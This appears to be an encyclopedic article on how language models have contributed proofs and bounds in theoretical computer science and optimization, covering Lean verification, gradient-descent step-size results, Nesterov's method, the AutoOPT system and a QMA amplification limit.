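# AI contributions to theoretical computer science, optimization and learning theory

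## What a bound is and how a proof is checked

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computation can do and what resources it needs. Optimization theory studies how much computation it takes to find the lowest point of a function, and learning theory studies how many examples a program needs before it generalizes. Since August 2025, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have contributed to all three fields. The early contributions were better bounds and single steps in proofs that people wrote. By the autumn of 2026, the models were producing whole proofs of long-open conjectures, and experts are still reviewing several of these.

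Before August 2025, people had little evidence of what to expect from the models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists searches in which a model proposed constructions and a program scored them, followed by gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 for an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. Every Olympiad problem is known to have a solution, so these scores did not show whether a model could complete a research proof alone. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) still called the answer "not yet clear".

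### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the gap between them

Many theorems in these fields put a limit on the resources a task needs, such as running time, the number of steps an optimization method takes, or the number of examples a learner sees. An upper bound is a proof that some method can do the task with a given amount of a resource, and a lower bound is a proof that no method can do it with less.

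The lecture notes *Lower Bounds* give the exact definition. Write T_A(X) for the running time of an algorithm A on an input X. The worst-case time of A is

T_A(n) = the maximum of T_A(X) over all inputs X of size n,

and the complexity of a problem is the smallest T_A(n) among all algorithms A that solve it. Anyone who describes an algorithm and counts its steps has therefore proved an upper bound. A lower bound takes more, because the proof has to cover every algorithm, including those that nobody has invented yet. Theorists often ignore constant factors. They write O(n log n) for a cost of at most some constant times n log n, and Ω(n log n) for a cost of at least some constant times n log n.

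One example is the problem of finding both the smallest and the largest of n different numbers when an algorithm may only compare two at a time. The obvious method finds the smallest with n − 1 comparisons and then the largest of the rest with n − 2, which gives an upper bound of 2n − 3. Finding the largest alone takes at least n − 1 comparisons, which gives a lower bound. For ten numbers, the number of comparisons needed is therefore between 9 and 17. The lecture notes *Adversary Arguments* (2010) close this gap by raising the lower bound and reducing the upper bound until they meet.

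The better algorithm first pairs the numbers and compares the two in each pair, which takes ⌊n/2⌋ comparisons. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up.) The smaller number of each pair goes into a low set and the larger into a high set, and a number without a partner goes into both. The smallest number must be in the low set and the largest in the high set, and finding each one takes ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 comparisons. The total is ⌈3n/2⌉ − 2, or 13 for ten numbers.

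The proof of the lower bound uses an imagined opponent who has not fixed the list in advance. The opponent answers each comparison in whatever way helps the algorithm least, while staying consistent with earlier answers. Every number starts with two marks, a plus that it keeps as long as it could still be the largest and a minus that it keeps as long as it could still be the smallest. The algorithm cannot safely stop until only one plus and one minus remain, so it must remove 2n − 2 of the 2n marks. Comparing two numbers that both have both marks removes two marks, because the smaller number loses its plus and the larger loses its minus. In every other comparison, the opponent can answer so that at most one mark is removed. Each two-mark comparison uses up two fully marked numbers, so there can be at most ⌊n/2⌋ of them, and any algorithm needs at least 2n − 2 − ⌊n/2⌋ comparisons. This equals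 ⌈3n/2⌉ − 2, which matches the upper bound and closes the problem.

The argument covers algorithms that can only compare pairs of numbers. Theorists call a specification of what an algorithm may do a model of computation, and a lower bound proved in one model can fail in another. Finding the largest of a thousand numbers takes 999 comparisons, but ten questions are enough if the algorithm may ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the largest number is in an odd position.

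When the upper and lower bounds differ, closing the gap is an open problem, and progress can come from improving either bound. Mistakes are easier to find in a new algorithm, because people can run it on examples and have a fair chance of seeing an error. With a lower bound there is nothing to run, so people have to find any mistake by checking the proof.

### Reductions, classes and conditional results

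Many lower bounds are derived from earlier ones by reduction. A reduction is a procedure that translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the second gives a solution to the first. For example, a program that finds the two closest numbers in a list can also detect duplicates, because the list contains a duplicate exactly when the two numbers it returns are equal. Detecting duplicates takes Ω(n log n) steps in a standard model whose steps compare polynomial expressions in the inputs, so finding the closest pair also takes Ω(n log n) steps in that model. The same reduction would not turn a lower bound for finding the closest pair into one for detecting duplicates.

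A complexity class is a set of computational problems that one can solve, or whose solutions one can check, with the same kind and amount of resources. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables makes a logical formula true, where each clause of the formula involves three of the variables. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT in polynomial time, so if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would also be in P.

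A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, most specialists expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ above zero. Theorists use such conjectures as premises in conditional results, which have the form "if the conjecture holds, this problem has no fast algorithm". The proof is typically a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would give an algorithm for 3-SAT faster than the conjecture allows. This proof is complete even though the conjecture is unproved. If somebody refutes the conjecture, the implication remains true but is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard.

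### The stages of research

Tian and Narayanan (2026) complain in *From Formulation to Articulation* that "the AI proved the theorem" can describe very different events. A model may have supplied one lemma in an argument that people otherwise built, or it may have written nearly everything around a reduction that a person found. They divide research into formulation, solution, verification and articulation, while Liu counts six stages and Abouzaid and colleagues count three. The cases below require five: asking the question, finding the approach, developing the proof, checking it, and writing the exposition. Approach and proof are separate stages because the idea and the derivation can come from different contributors. Each case includes a description of the stages that the model carried out.

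Tests of models have so far concentrated on the middle of this list. Abouzaid and colleagues posed ten questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They did not test choosing questions or building theories. Their successor project, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), rates discovering conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving, but proposes no concrete way to measure it in an AI system.

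Tian and Narayanan sort reasoning into four grades: not fully checked by anyone, checked by the authors, checked by an independent expert, and verified by a proof assistant. A whole result gets the grade of its least-checked essential part. One of their cases is a pair of bounds on the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a communication line that loses bits. Software agents drafted the paper, and code for exact or interval checks supports the numerical part. But the author, Papailiopoulos, has said that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had fully checked the reasoning when the paper was released. They treat the origin of a result separately from its checking, so a lemma that a model found remains the model's contribution after a person verifies it. Below, "claim" means a result that no independent expert has confirmed by the date given.

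Exposition is a separate stage because a correct proof can still be nearly useless to a reader. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, finds that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He also reports dozens of AI-generated submissions to an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to vouch for them.

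### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language in which a person or a model writes a proof so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A formalization is a statement and its proof rewritten in such a language. Here is a complete one:

```
theorem flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions p and q and a proof h that both hold, and it sets the goal "q and p". The proof term after `:=` builds the required proof from h. In it, `h.2` is the half of h that proves q, `h.1` is the half that proves p, and the brackets join them in the new order. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as an object of that type. It checks a proof by computing the term's type and comparing it with the statement. If the halves were in the wrong order, the types would not match and Lean would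 reject the file.

People and models rarely write long proof terms by hand. Instead they write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and each tactic generates a piece of the term. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel only checks the finished terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot turn a false statement into an accepted theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic.

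Some assumptions always remain at the bottom, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones that a theorem and everything beneath it use. The section of Lean's reference on validating proofs treats three as standard:

- `propext`: equivalent propositions are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one may pick an element from anything that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: elements that a given relation connects become equal once one passes to the quotient.

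If `sorryAx` appears on the list, the proof is incomplete, since `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relies on the output of compiled code. Any other entry is an assumption that somebody added.

The same guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" code, along with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk settings it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. The guide lists human error in the trusted statement as one of the remaining risks.

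### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel has no access to what a mathematician meant. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a toy example, which in Lean would look roughly like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := Nat.Prime p ∧ p > 3

theorem mod_six (p : ℕ) (h : IsPrime p) : p % 6 = 1 ∨ p % 6 = 5
```

The theorem is true because a prime above 3 is divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so it leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A proof would pass Lean's kernel, and the list of axioms would look ordinary, because the restriction to p > 3 is in a definition rather than an axiom. A paper that stated the result as "every prime leaves remainder 1 or 5" would be wrong about 2 and 3, even though the Lean proof was valid.

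Bounds can have the same flaw, because a formal lower bound needs a definition of "algorithm". Suppose the definition for the smallest-and-largest problem allowed only algorithms that fix all their comparisons in advance. A Lean proof of ⌈3n/2⌉ − 2 would be valid, but it would not cover the pairing algorithm described above, which chooses later comparisons based on earlier results.

This kind of drift happens in practice. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports valid proofs of statements that assumed what the theorem should have derived, or that used definitions too narrow to cover all the intended cases. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a Lean formalization by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol exposed gaps that several AI reviews of the written argument had missed. But comparing the first Lean version with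 the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem depended on hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions.

A formal statement that is too strong is false, so people tend to discover the error when they cannot prove it. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistical learning theory, had three false statements that survived repeated AI review. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a human constructed counterexamples. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice because its proof compiles. One remedy is to make the weakness explicit. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) turns geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library cannot yet express into named hypotheses, each with a comment citing its informal source, so that readers can see the certificate is a conditional result.

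Even when a formal statement matches the printed theorem, a valid Lean proof of it does not show that the printed argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put that argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof established the theorem even though the written proof was wrong. They also found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. An intermediate estimate in the printed proof controls m derivatives of a solution by m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Bastounis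 and colleagues do not say that the printed proof is false, and they accept that Lean establishes the main theorem.

Formalization still saves a great deal of work. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, the correctness of the proof depends only on the kernel. Some statements are harder to confirm than others. Guu contrasts Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, with his own Moonshine theorem, whose terms come from two libraries too large to inspect quickly. An inequality about a sequence of real numbers is almost as easy to confirm as Fermat's Last Theorem. A theorem about complexity classes is harder, because the file must first define machines, running time and the encoding of inputs, and a reader has to check each definition.

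## A step-size bound in convex optimization and what followed

Gradient descent is the basic method for finding the lowest point of a function f. From the current point x_n, it computes the gradient ∇f(x_n), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the opposite way:

x_{n+1} = x_n − η∇f(x_n).

The step size η sets how far gradient descent moves along the negative gradient in one iteration. Theorists usually start with smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, the smoothness constant. A classical theorem guarantees that gradient descent converges on these functions for every step size below 2/L.

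In March 2025, Barzilai and Shamir asked a new question about this old method. If the points (n, f(x_n)) are joined with straight lines, for which step sizes is the resulting curve convex? Convexity here means that no iteration lowers the function by more than the iteration before it. This matters for deciding when to stop, because if the curve is convex and one step gains little, every later step gains at most as much. If the curve is not convex, a plateau may come just before a sharp drop.

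### Quadratic functions and a counterexample

For convex quadratics, the curve of function values is convex at every step size below 2/L, so any counterexample has to be non-quadratic. After a suitable choice of axes, a convex quadratic with its minimum at zero has the form f(x) = ½(λ₁x₁² + … + λ_d x_d²), with every λ_i between 0 and L. One iteration of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the coordinate x_i by 1 − ηλ_i, so the function value after n iterations is a sum of terms c·qⁿ, where q = (1 − ηλ_i)² and c is at least zero. The next iteration lowers such a term by c·qⁿ(1 − q), and the one after that lowers it by c·qⁿ⁺¹(1 − q). The first decrease minus the second is c·qⁿ(1 − q)², which is never negative, so the decreases never grow and the curve is convex.

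After a small change to a quadratic, gradient descent can lower the function by more on its second step than on its first. With L = 1, let f(x) = x²/2 for x ≥ −0.6 and f(x) = −0.6x − 0.18 for x < −0.6, which replaces the left part of the quadratic with a straight line. With a step size of 1.8, gradient descent started at x = 1 moves to −0.8 and then to 0.28. The function values are 0.5, 0.3 and about 0.04, so the function falls by 0.2 and then by about 0.26. The first step overshoots the minimum and lands on the straight part, where the slope is gentler than the quadratic's, so the second step is shorter and ends much nearer the minimum than it would on the quadratic.

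In the first version of their paper, Barzilai and Shamir proved that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1/L. They also gave a counterexample for step sizes above 1.75/L. That left the range between 1/L and 1.75/L open.

### GPT-5 Pro's proof of 1.5/L

On 20 August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, uploaded this first version to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to improve the step-size condition in the first theorem without adding any hypotheses. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model reasoned for 17 minutes and 35 seconds and returned a proof that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

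The full proof below shows that D_{k+1} ≤ D_k, where D_k = f(x_k) − f(x_{k+1}) is the decrease in iteration k. Let g_k be the gradient at x_k, and let Δ_k = g_{k+1} − g_k be the change in the gradient. The inner product of vectors a and b is written ⟨a, b⟩, and the length of a is written ‖a‖.

1. At any point x, a smooth convex function lies above its tangent at y by at least ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²/(2L). Taking x = x_k and y = x_{k+1} gives a lower bound on the first decrease: D_k ≥ η⟨g_{k+1}, g_k⟩ + ‖Δ_k‖²/(2L).
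2. A convex function cannot fall faster during a step than its slope at the start of the step allows. This gives an upper bound on the next decrease: D_{k+1} ≤ η‖g_{k+1}‖².
3. Subtracting the second bound from the first and writing g_{k+1} as g_k + Δ_k gives D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ −η⟨g_k, Δ_k⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δ_k‖².
4. Gradients of smooth convex functions also satisfy ⟨Δ_k, x_{k+1} − x_k⟩ ≥ ‖Δ_k‖²/L, a property called cocoercivity. Since x_{k+1} − x_k = −ηg_k, the term −η⟨g_k, Δ_k⟩ in step 3 is at least ‖Δ_k‖²/L.

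Together these give D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δ_k‖², and the right-hand side is not negative as long as η ≤ 1.5/L.

The argument loses precision in step 2, which is exact only if the slope stays constant throughout the second gradient step. On a function of one variable, step 4 is exact only if the slope changes at the full rate L all the way from x_k to x_{k+1}. When η is above 1/L, the second gradient step goes back into that stretch, where the slope is changing. The two inequalities therefore cannot both be exact unless the gradient has stopped changing, so a better combination of inequalities can go beyond 1.5/L.

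Bubeck estimates that some experts could have found the improvement in a few hours and that most would have needed a few days. The model's proof followed an existing line of work. Barzilai and Shamir had already posed the question, and Bubeck describes the model's argument as a more canonical variant of their first proof.

### The better bound in version 2

Barzilai and Shamir had closed the gap in April 2025, four months before the test, when they posted a second version of the paper with Zamani as a third author. It proves that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro's bound was weaker than this result, which was already public, so the experiment added nothing to what mathematicians knew about gradient descent.

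Bubeck knew about version 2 and chose the paper because of it, to see whether the model could get there from version 1. Success would suggest that the model could have sped up the original research. The model improved the bound from 1/L to 1.5/L, two thirds of the way to version 2's 1.75/L. In the published account, the test appears in a chapter on rediscovering known results.

The best evidence that the model did not copy from version 2 is its weaker bound, since a copy would presumably have reached 1.75/L. The human proof of 1.75/L also depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities that makes certain terms cancel, and the model's proof uses nothing like it. Bubeck inspected the reasoning traces and found no web search. He also says that the paper was too recent to be in the training data and that the data contained no trace of the question. Outsiders cannot check his claims about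 the training data, because OpenAI does not publish it. But even if the data included version 2, that would do little to explain why the model produced a weaker bound with a different proof.

Version 1 helped the model considerably, though, because it contained a proof to modify and a counterexample showing that no bound above 1.75/L was possible. Bubeck also reports that OpenAI's internal models, which can think for a few hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L from the question alone, without seeing version 1. This is weaker evidence than the August test because he gives neither the proof nor the date of that run, and version 2 had been public for up to seven months when he published.

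### Nesterov's method converges to a point

The next case involved a problem that was still open. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov introduced an accelerated form of gradient descent, which adds momentum by carrying part of each move over into the next:

x_{k+1} = y_k − (1/L)∇f(y_k)

y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + ((t_k − 1)/t_{k+1})(x_{k+1} − x_k)

The momentum parameter is typically t_k = (k + 2)/2. After k iterations, the gap between f(x_k) and the minimum value is at most of order 1/k², compared with 1/k for plain gradient descent.

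These rates describe the function values and do not establish whether the points x_k converge. A convex function can have many minimizers, and a method could in principle drift along the set of minimizers forever while its function values converge. Plain gradient descent always converges to a single minimizer. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that Nesterov's method does too, which had been an open problem. Their theorem covers every smooth convex function of finitely many variables that has a minimizer, and shows that x_k and y_k converge to the same one.

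They first solved a simplified version in which time runs continuously. The method then becomes the differential equation

Ẍ(t) + (3/t)Ẋ(t) + ∇f(X(t)) = 0,

which describes a ball rolling in the bowl with friction that fades over time. Earlier researchers had proved convergence when the friction is r/t with r above 3. Their proofs depend on showing that two integrals are finite, and the known techniques for this fail at r = 3, which is Nesterov's case. Jang and Ryu avoid the integrals and suspect that they may be infinite.

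Their proof starts from a standard energy. For any minimizer z, with f* as the minimum value, let

E_z(t) = t²(f(X(t)) − f*) + ½‖tẊ(t) + 2(X(t) − z)‖².

This energy never increases and never falls below zero, so it converges to a limit. The path X(t) also stays in a bounded region, so it must keep returning arbitrarily close to at least one point, and every such point is a minimizer. Suppose there were two of them, a and b. Subtracting E_b from E_a cancels the function values and the squared speed. If h(t) = ‖X(t) − a‖² − ‖X(t) − b‖², what remains is

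t·h′(t) + 2h(t) = E_a(t) − E_b(t).

The right-hand side converges to some number c. Multiplying the equation by t and integrating shows that h(t) converges to c/2. But h is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the path is near a, and to ‖a − b‖² whenever it is near b. A convergent function cannot keep returning to two different values, so a and b must be the same point.

The proof for Nesterov's actual method uses the same subtraction, with sums in place of integrals. Jang and Ryu extend the proof to the optimized gradient method, a related modern method whose guarantee is better by a factor of 2.

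### Who found the proof

Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried the problem before, as had several others in the field. He chose it for GPT-5 Pro because he suspected it had a short solution. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), the work took about twelve hours over three days and involved nearly a dozen approaches. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) describes three evenings from 8 p.m. to midnight. The model's first proof contained a calculation mistake, which Ryu corrected. He added valid intermediate steps to a growing prompt and directed the model to other approaches when one stopped producing progress.

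Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. They say they filtered out the errors, kept a consistent set of established facts, picked the promising lines of argument and decided when an approach was exhausted. The model generated arguments and ruled out dead ends quickly. Ryu told OpenAI that working alone he would have given up after three days.

The accounts differ on who completed the argument. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final proof argument. OpenAI, surprisingly, gives its own model less credit. It says the model's decisive suggestion was incorrect as written, and that Ryu saw what was valuable in it, developed it more rigorously himself and wrote the final proof. In both accounts, Ryu guided the work throughout. OpenAI Academy adds that he has since joined OpenAI, where he works on improving the models' mathematics.

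After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt asking for the continuous-time proof. They report that GPT-5 Pro used it to produce a correct proof on the third trial. This does not show that the twelve hours of steering were unnecessary, because the prompt includes the fact that the statement is true and ends with advice to consider pairs of possible cluster points, the points to which the path keeps returning. Jang and Ryu call this hint mild, but it nearly reveals what they say is the crucial step, subtracting the energies of two such points, which Ryu and others had missed.

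The transcript that Jang and Ryu print as the successful trial also has a gap. The one-prompt proof uses a different energy, subtracts from it the integral of s(f(X(s)) − f*) up to time t, and relies without proof on the result staying bounded below. This is true only if the integral remains finite as t grows, which is one of the two estimates that existing techniques cannot supply at r = 3, and Jang and Ryu suspect it may be false. Using E_z and the integration step described above repairs the argument, so the model did find the central idea.

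An earlier version of Jang and Ryu's paper also claimed partial results for r between 1 and 3. They withdrew that claim after finding an error that invalidated the whole argument for it. They explain that they had checked this part less carefully because it was not the main result and looked like a plausible extension of it. Ryu had checked the main proof more than three times and had a student verify it before he announced it.

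Specialists also confirmed the main theorem almost at once. Ryu posted the continuous-time result on 21 October 2025. On 24 October, the day he announced the result for Nesterov's actual, discrete method, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen sent him a manuscript that proved it too. Their proof built on his first post but was independent of the second, and it also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. This supports Jang and Ryu's view that getting from the continuous proof to the discrete one was the easy part, which they say would have taken them a day or two without the model. GPT-5 and later versions failed when they asked them to prove the discrete theorem directly. Starting with the simplified problem, as is standard in the field, was therefore one of the most important decisions.

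### Performance estimation

The proof of the 1.5/L bound uses a weighted sum of a few standard inequalities, as do many proofs about gradient methods. Since the work of Drori and Teboulle in 2014, researchers have been able to find the weights by computer, using a technique called performance estimation. It finds the worst-case performance of an optimization method by solving another optimization problem.

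Suppose a method takes N gradient steps, and the question is how large the error can be at the end. The worst case is a maximum over all smooth convex functions, and there are infinitely many of those. But the method only uses the function at the points it visits. Performance estimation therefore replaces f by a finite list that holds the position x_i, gradient g_i and value f_i at each visited point and at a minimizer. Such a list comes from a real smooth convex function exactly when

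f_i − f_j − ⟨g_j, x_i − x_j⟩ − ‖g_i − g_j‖²/(2L) ≥ 0

for every pair of points i and j. This is the inequality in step 1 of GPT-5 Pro's proof. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur proved that nothing is lost by keeping only these finitely many conditions.

The conditions depend on the vectors only through their inner products. If the entries of the matrix of inner products are the unknowns, the search for the worst function becomes a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. Every such program has a dual, whose unknowns are non-negative weights on the inequalities. Any solution of the dual is a proof, because adding the inequalities with those weights gives a bound that holds for every function in the class. Barzilai and Shamir's question also fits this form and needs only three consecutive points. The answer is the largest η for which no list of data makes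 the second decrease larger than the first.

The computer can also choose the method. The step sizes then become unknowns alongside the weights, and each solution contains an algorithm and a proof of its rate. This larger problem is no longer convex and is much harder to solve. The output is a table of numbers for one particular N, so someone still has to find a formula that gives the numbers for every N and prove that it works. Until recently, researchers did that part by hand. For example, Drori and Teboulle computed the optimized gradient method numerically, and Kim and Fessler later found its formula.

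### AutoOPT

Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, hand this missing part to a language model. Their system, AutoOPT, is a set of instructions and tools for an AI agent, and it works in four stages:

1. **Numerical design.** The agent interviews the user about the class of functions, the measure of error and the number of steps. It writes out the performance estimation problem and, once the user has approved the mathematics, generates and runs the code that solves it.
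2. **Symbolic discovery.** A frontier model receives the numbers and looks for a formula that fits them for every N. It then rewrites the method so that it needs little memory, and drafts a conventional proof.
3. **Formal verification.** The agent translates the theorem and proof into Lean and checks them with the kernel and the comparator tool described earlier. The human authors then confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.
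4. **Interpretation.** The authors decide whether the result is worth publishing and explain it to readers.

A person approves the output of every AutoOPT stage before the next one begins, although the paper's title describes end-to-end automation. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through a $200-a-month subscription and ran the numerical work on a laptop. They contrast their approach with other AI-assisted optimization results of 2026, such as a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro that closed a gap open since 1996 in optimization without gradients. In those cases, a person gave a model a known open question and arranged the checking afterward. AutoOPT instead starts from a design problem, and its numerical stage shows what the best method looks like before the model attempts a proof.

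The first case study is a search for the method that makes the final gradient as small as possible on a smooth convex function. A small gradient is a useful target because a user can measure it, whereas the distance to the minimum value is usually unknown. The Stage 2 prompts that Kim and colleagues print include numerical solutions for every N from 1 to 25. The solver had certified the first five as globally optimal and the others only as locally optimal. The solution for N = 25 contains 325 step sizes.

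The resulting method, lemniscate acceleration, gets all its coefficients from one sequence that falls from ρ₀ = 1 to ρ_{N+1} = 0 and satisfies

Ω_N(ρ_k − ρ_{k+1})² = ρ_k(1 − ρ_{k+1}²).

Kim and colleagues show that for each N exactly one number Ω_N makes this possible. If the starting point is at distance R from a minimizer, the guarantee is

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ L²R²/Ω_N² ≤ ϖ⁴L²R²/(N + 1)⁴.

Here ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant, defined as twice the integral of 1/√(1 − x⁴) from 0 to 1 and best known from the geometry of a figure-eight curve. When N is large, the differences ρ_k − ρ_{k+1} are small, and taking square roots in the recurrence shows that N + 1 is roughly √Ω_N times the integral of 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ²)) from 0 to 1. Substituting ρ = x² turns that integral into ϖ, so Ω_N is close to (N + 1)²/ϖ².

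The proof tracks a quantity V_k that never increases between iterations. V_k starts at no more than LR²/(2Ω_N) and ends at no less than Ω_N‖∇f(x_N)‖²/(2L), and comparing these bounds gives the guarantee. The model built V_k from the weights found in the numerical stage, so the final proof still depends on the certificate from performance estimation.

Nesterov and colleagues had already reached the 1/N⁴ rate by running one method for the first half of the iterations and another for the second half, and a known lower bound shows that no method can improve on the power of N. For even N, their two-phase scheme guarantees a bound of 64L²R²/(N + 2)⁴. Lemniscate acceleration reduces the constant from 64 to ϖ⁴ ≈ 47.27, which improves the bound by a factor of about 1.35 for large N. The improvement is greater for short runs. With six steps, the values of Ω_N that Kim and colleagues tabulate give a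 bound of about L²R²/209, compared with L²R²/64 for the two-phase scheme.

The second case study concerns functions that also curve upward at a rate of at least μ everywhere, which theorists call strongly convex. Taylor and Drori had found a method for reducing the function value on this class, ITEM-f, but only as numerical values. AutoOPT produced the formula, and with it the guarantee

f(x_N) − f* ≤ 4(1 − √(μ/L))^{2N}(f(x₀) − f*).

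When L is a hundred times μ, each step multiplies the guaranteed error by 0.81. The factor per step matches the known lower bound for long runs, so only the formula and the proof remained to be found, not a faster rate.

Kim and colleagues formalized the main convergence theorems of both case studies in Lean, so these theorems meet Tian and Narayanan's highest grade of checking. The theorems are inequalities about short recurrences, and their formal statements are easy to confirm, so the two methods' convergence rates are well established. The Lean proofs do not cover whether either method is the best possible for every N. For lemniscate acceleration, the evidence for this in the Stage 2 data is limited to the five values of N that the solver certified.

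## One step of a proof in quantum complexity

In September 2025, a language model supplied one step in the proof of a new theorem about quantum computing. Aaronson and Witteveen (2025), in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, proved that there is a limit to how reliable a standard method can make quantum proofs. The model's step is a single formula, so its contribution can be separated exactly from the work people did around it.

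### QMA and its two kinds of error

QMA, short for Quantum Merlin–Arthur, is the quantum analogue of NP. Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, wants to convince Arthur that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. He sends Arthur a quantum state, the witness, and Arthur checks it with a polynomial-time quantum computer. Quantum measurements have random outcomes, so Arthur can make mistakes. A problem is in QMA if Arthur has a check with two properties:

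- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, Arthur accepts some witness with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, Arthur accepts every witness with probability at most 1/3.

The completeness error is the probability that Arthur rejects the best witness when the answer is yes. The soundness error is the highest probability with which Merlin can make him accept when the answer is no.

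The values 2/3 and 1/3 are only conventions, because Arthur can reduce both errors by amplification, most simply by running the check several times and taking a majority vote. With three independent runs, an acceptance probability of 2/3 rises to 20/27, or about 0.74, and one of 1/3 falls to about 0.26. The errors shrink exponentially as the number of runs grows. But Arthur cannot copy an unknown quantum state, and his check may damage the one he has, so Merlin has to send a fresh copy for every run. *Quantum Arthur-Merlin Games* (Marriott and Watrous, 2005) gives a method that achieves the same reduction using a witness of the original length.

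None of this brings the completeness error to zero. QMA₁ is the version of QMA in which Arthur must accept a good witness with certainty, and for about two decades theorists did not know whether the two classes were the same. They had known since the 1980s that the same requirement does not change MA, in which the witness is an ordinary string and Arthur has an ordinary computer with random bits.

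In June 2025, *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter* (Jeffery and Witteveen, 2025) brought the completeness error much closer to zero than any earlier result. The witness includes a counter, and its amplitudes, the numbers whose squares give probabilities, shrink by a constant factor from each counter value to the next. The contributions that would make Arthur reject cancel between neighboring values. With an infinite counter, they all cancel and completeness is perfect. A finite counter leaves an error at its last value, but r qubits (quantum bits) can count to 2^r, and by then the amplitude has shrunk by the constant factor 2^r times. This makes the completeness error about 2 to the power −2^r, which is doubly exponentially small. For r = 10, an exponentially small error of 2^(−10) is about one in a thousand, while the doubly exponentially small error is about 10^(−308).

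### What an oracle result proves

These amplification methods are all black-box, meaning that they run Arthur's original check, and sometimes its inverse, as a subroutine and do not depend on how the check works. After Witteveen gave a talk on the new method in August 2025, Aaronson asked him whether a black-box method could reduce the error further, for example to a triply exponentially small one.

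Theorists answer such questions with oracles. An oracle is an operation that every machine may apply in one step without access to how it works. A black-box method must still work when Arthur's check calls an oracle, so if an improvement is impossible for even one oracle, no black-box method can achieve it. Aaronson and Witteveen found an oracle for which no check with polynomial resources can make the completeness error more than doubly exponentially small. Jeffery and Witteveen's method is therefore the best possible black-box method for reducing completeness error. Aaronson and Witteveen also showed that black-box methods cannot make the soundness error more than exponentially small.

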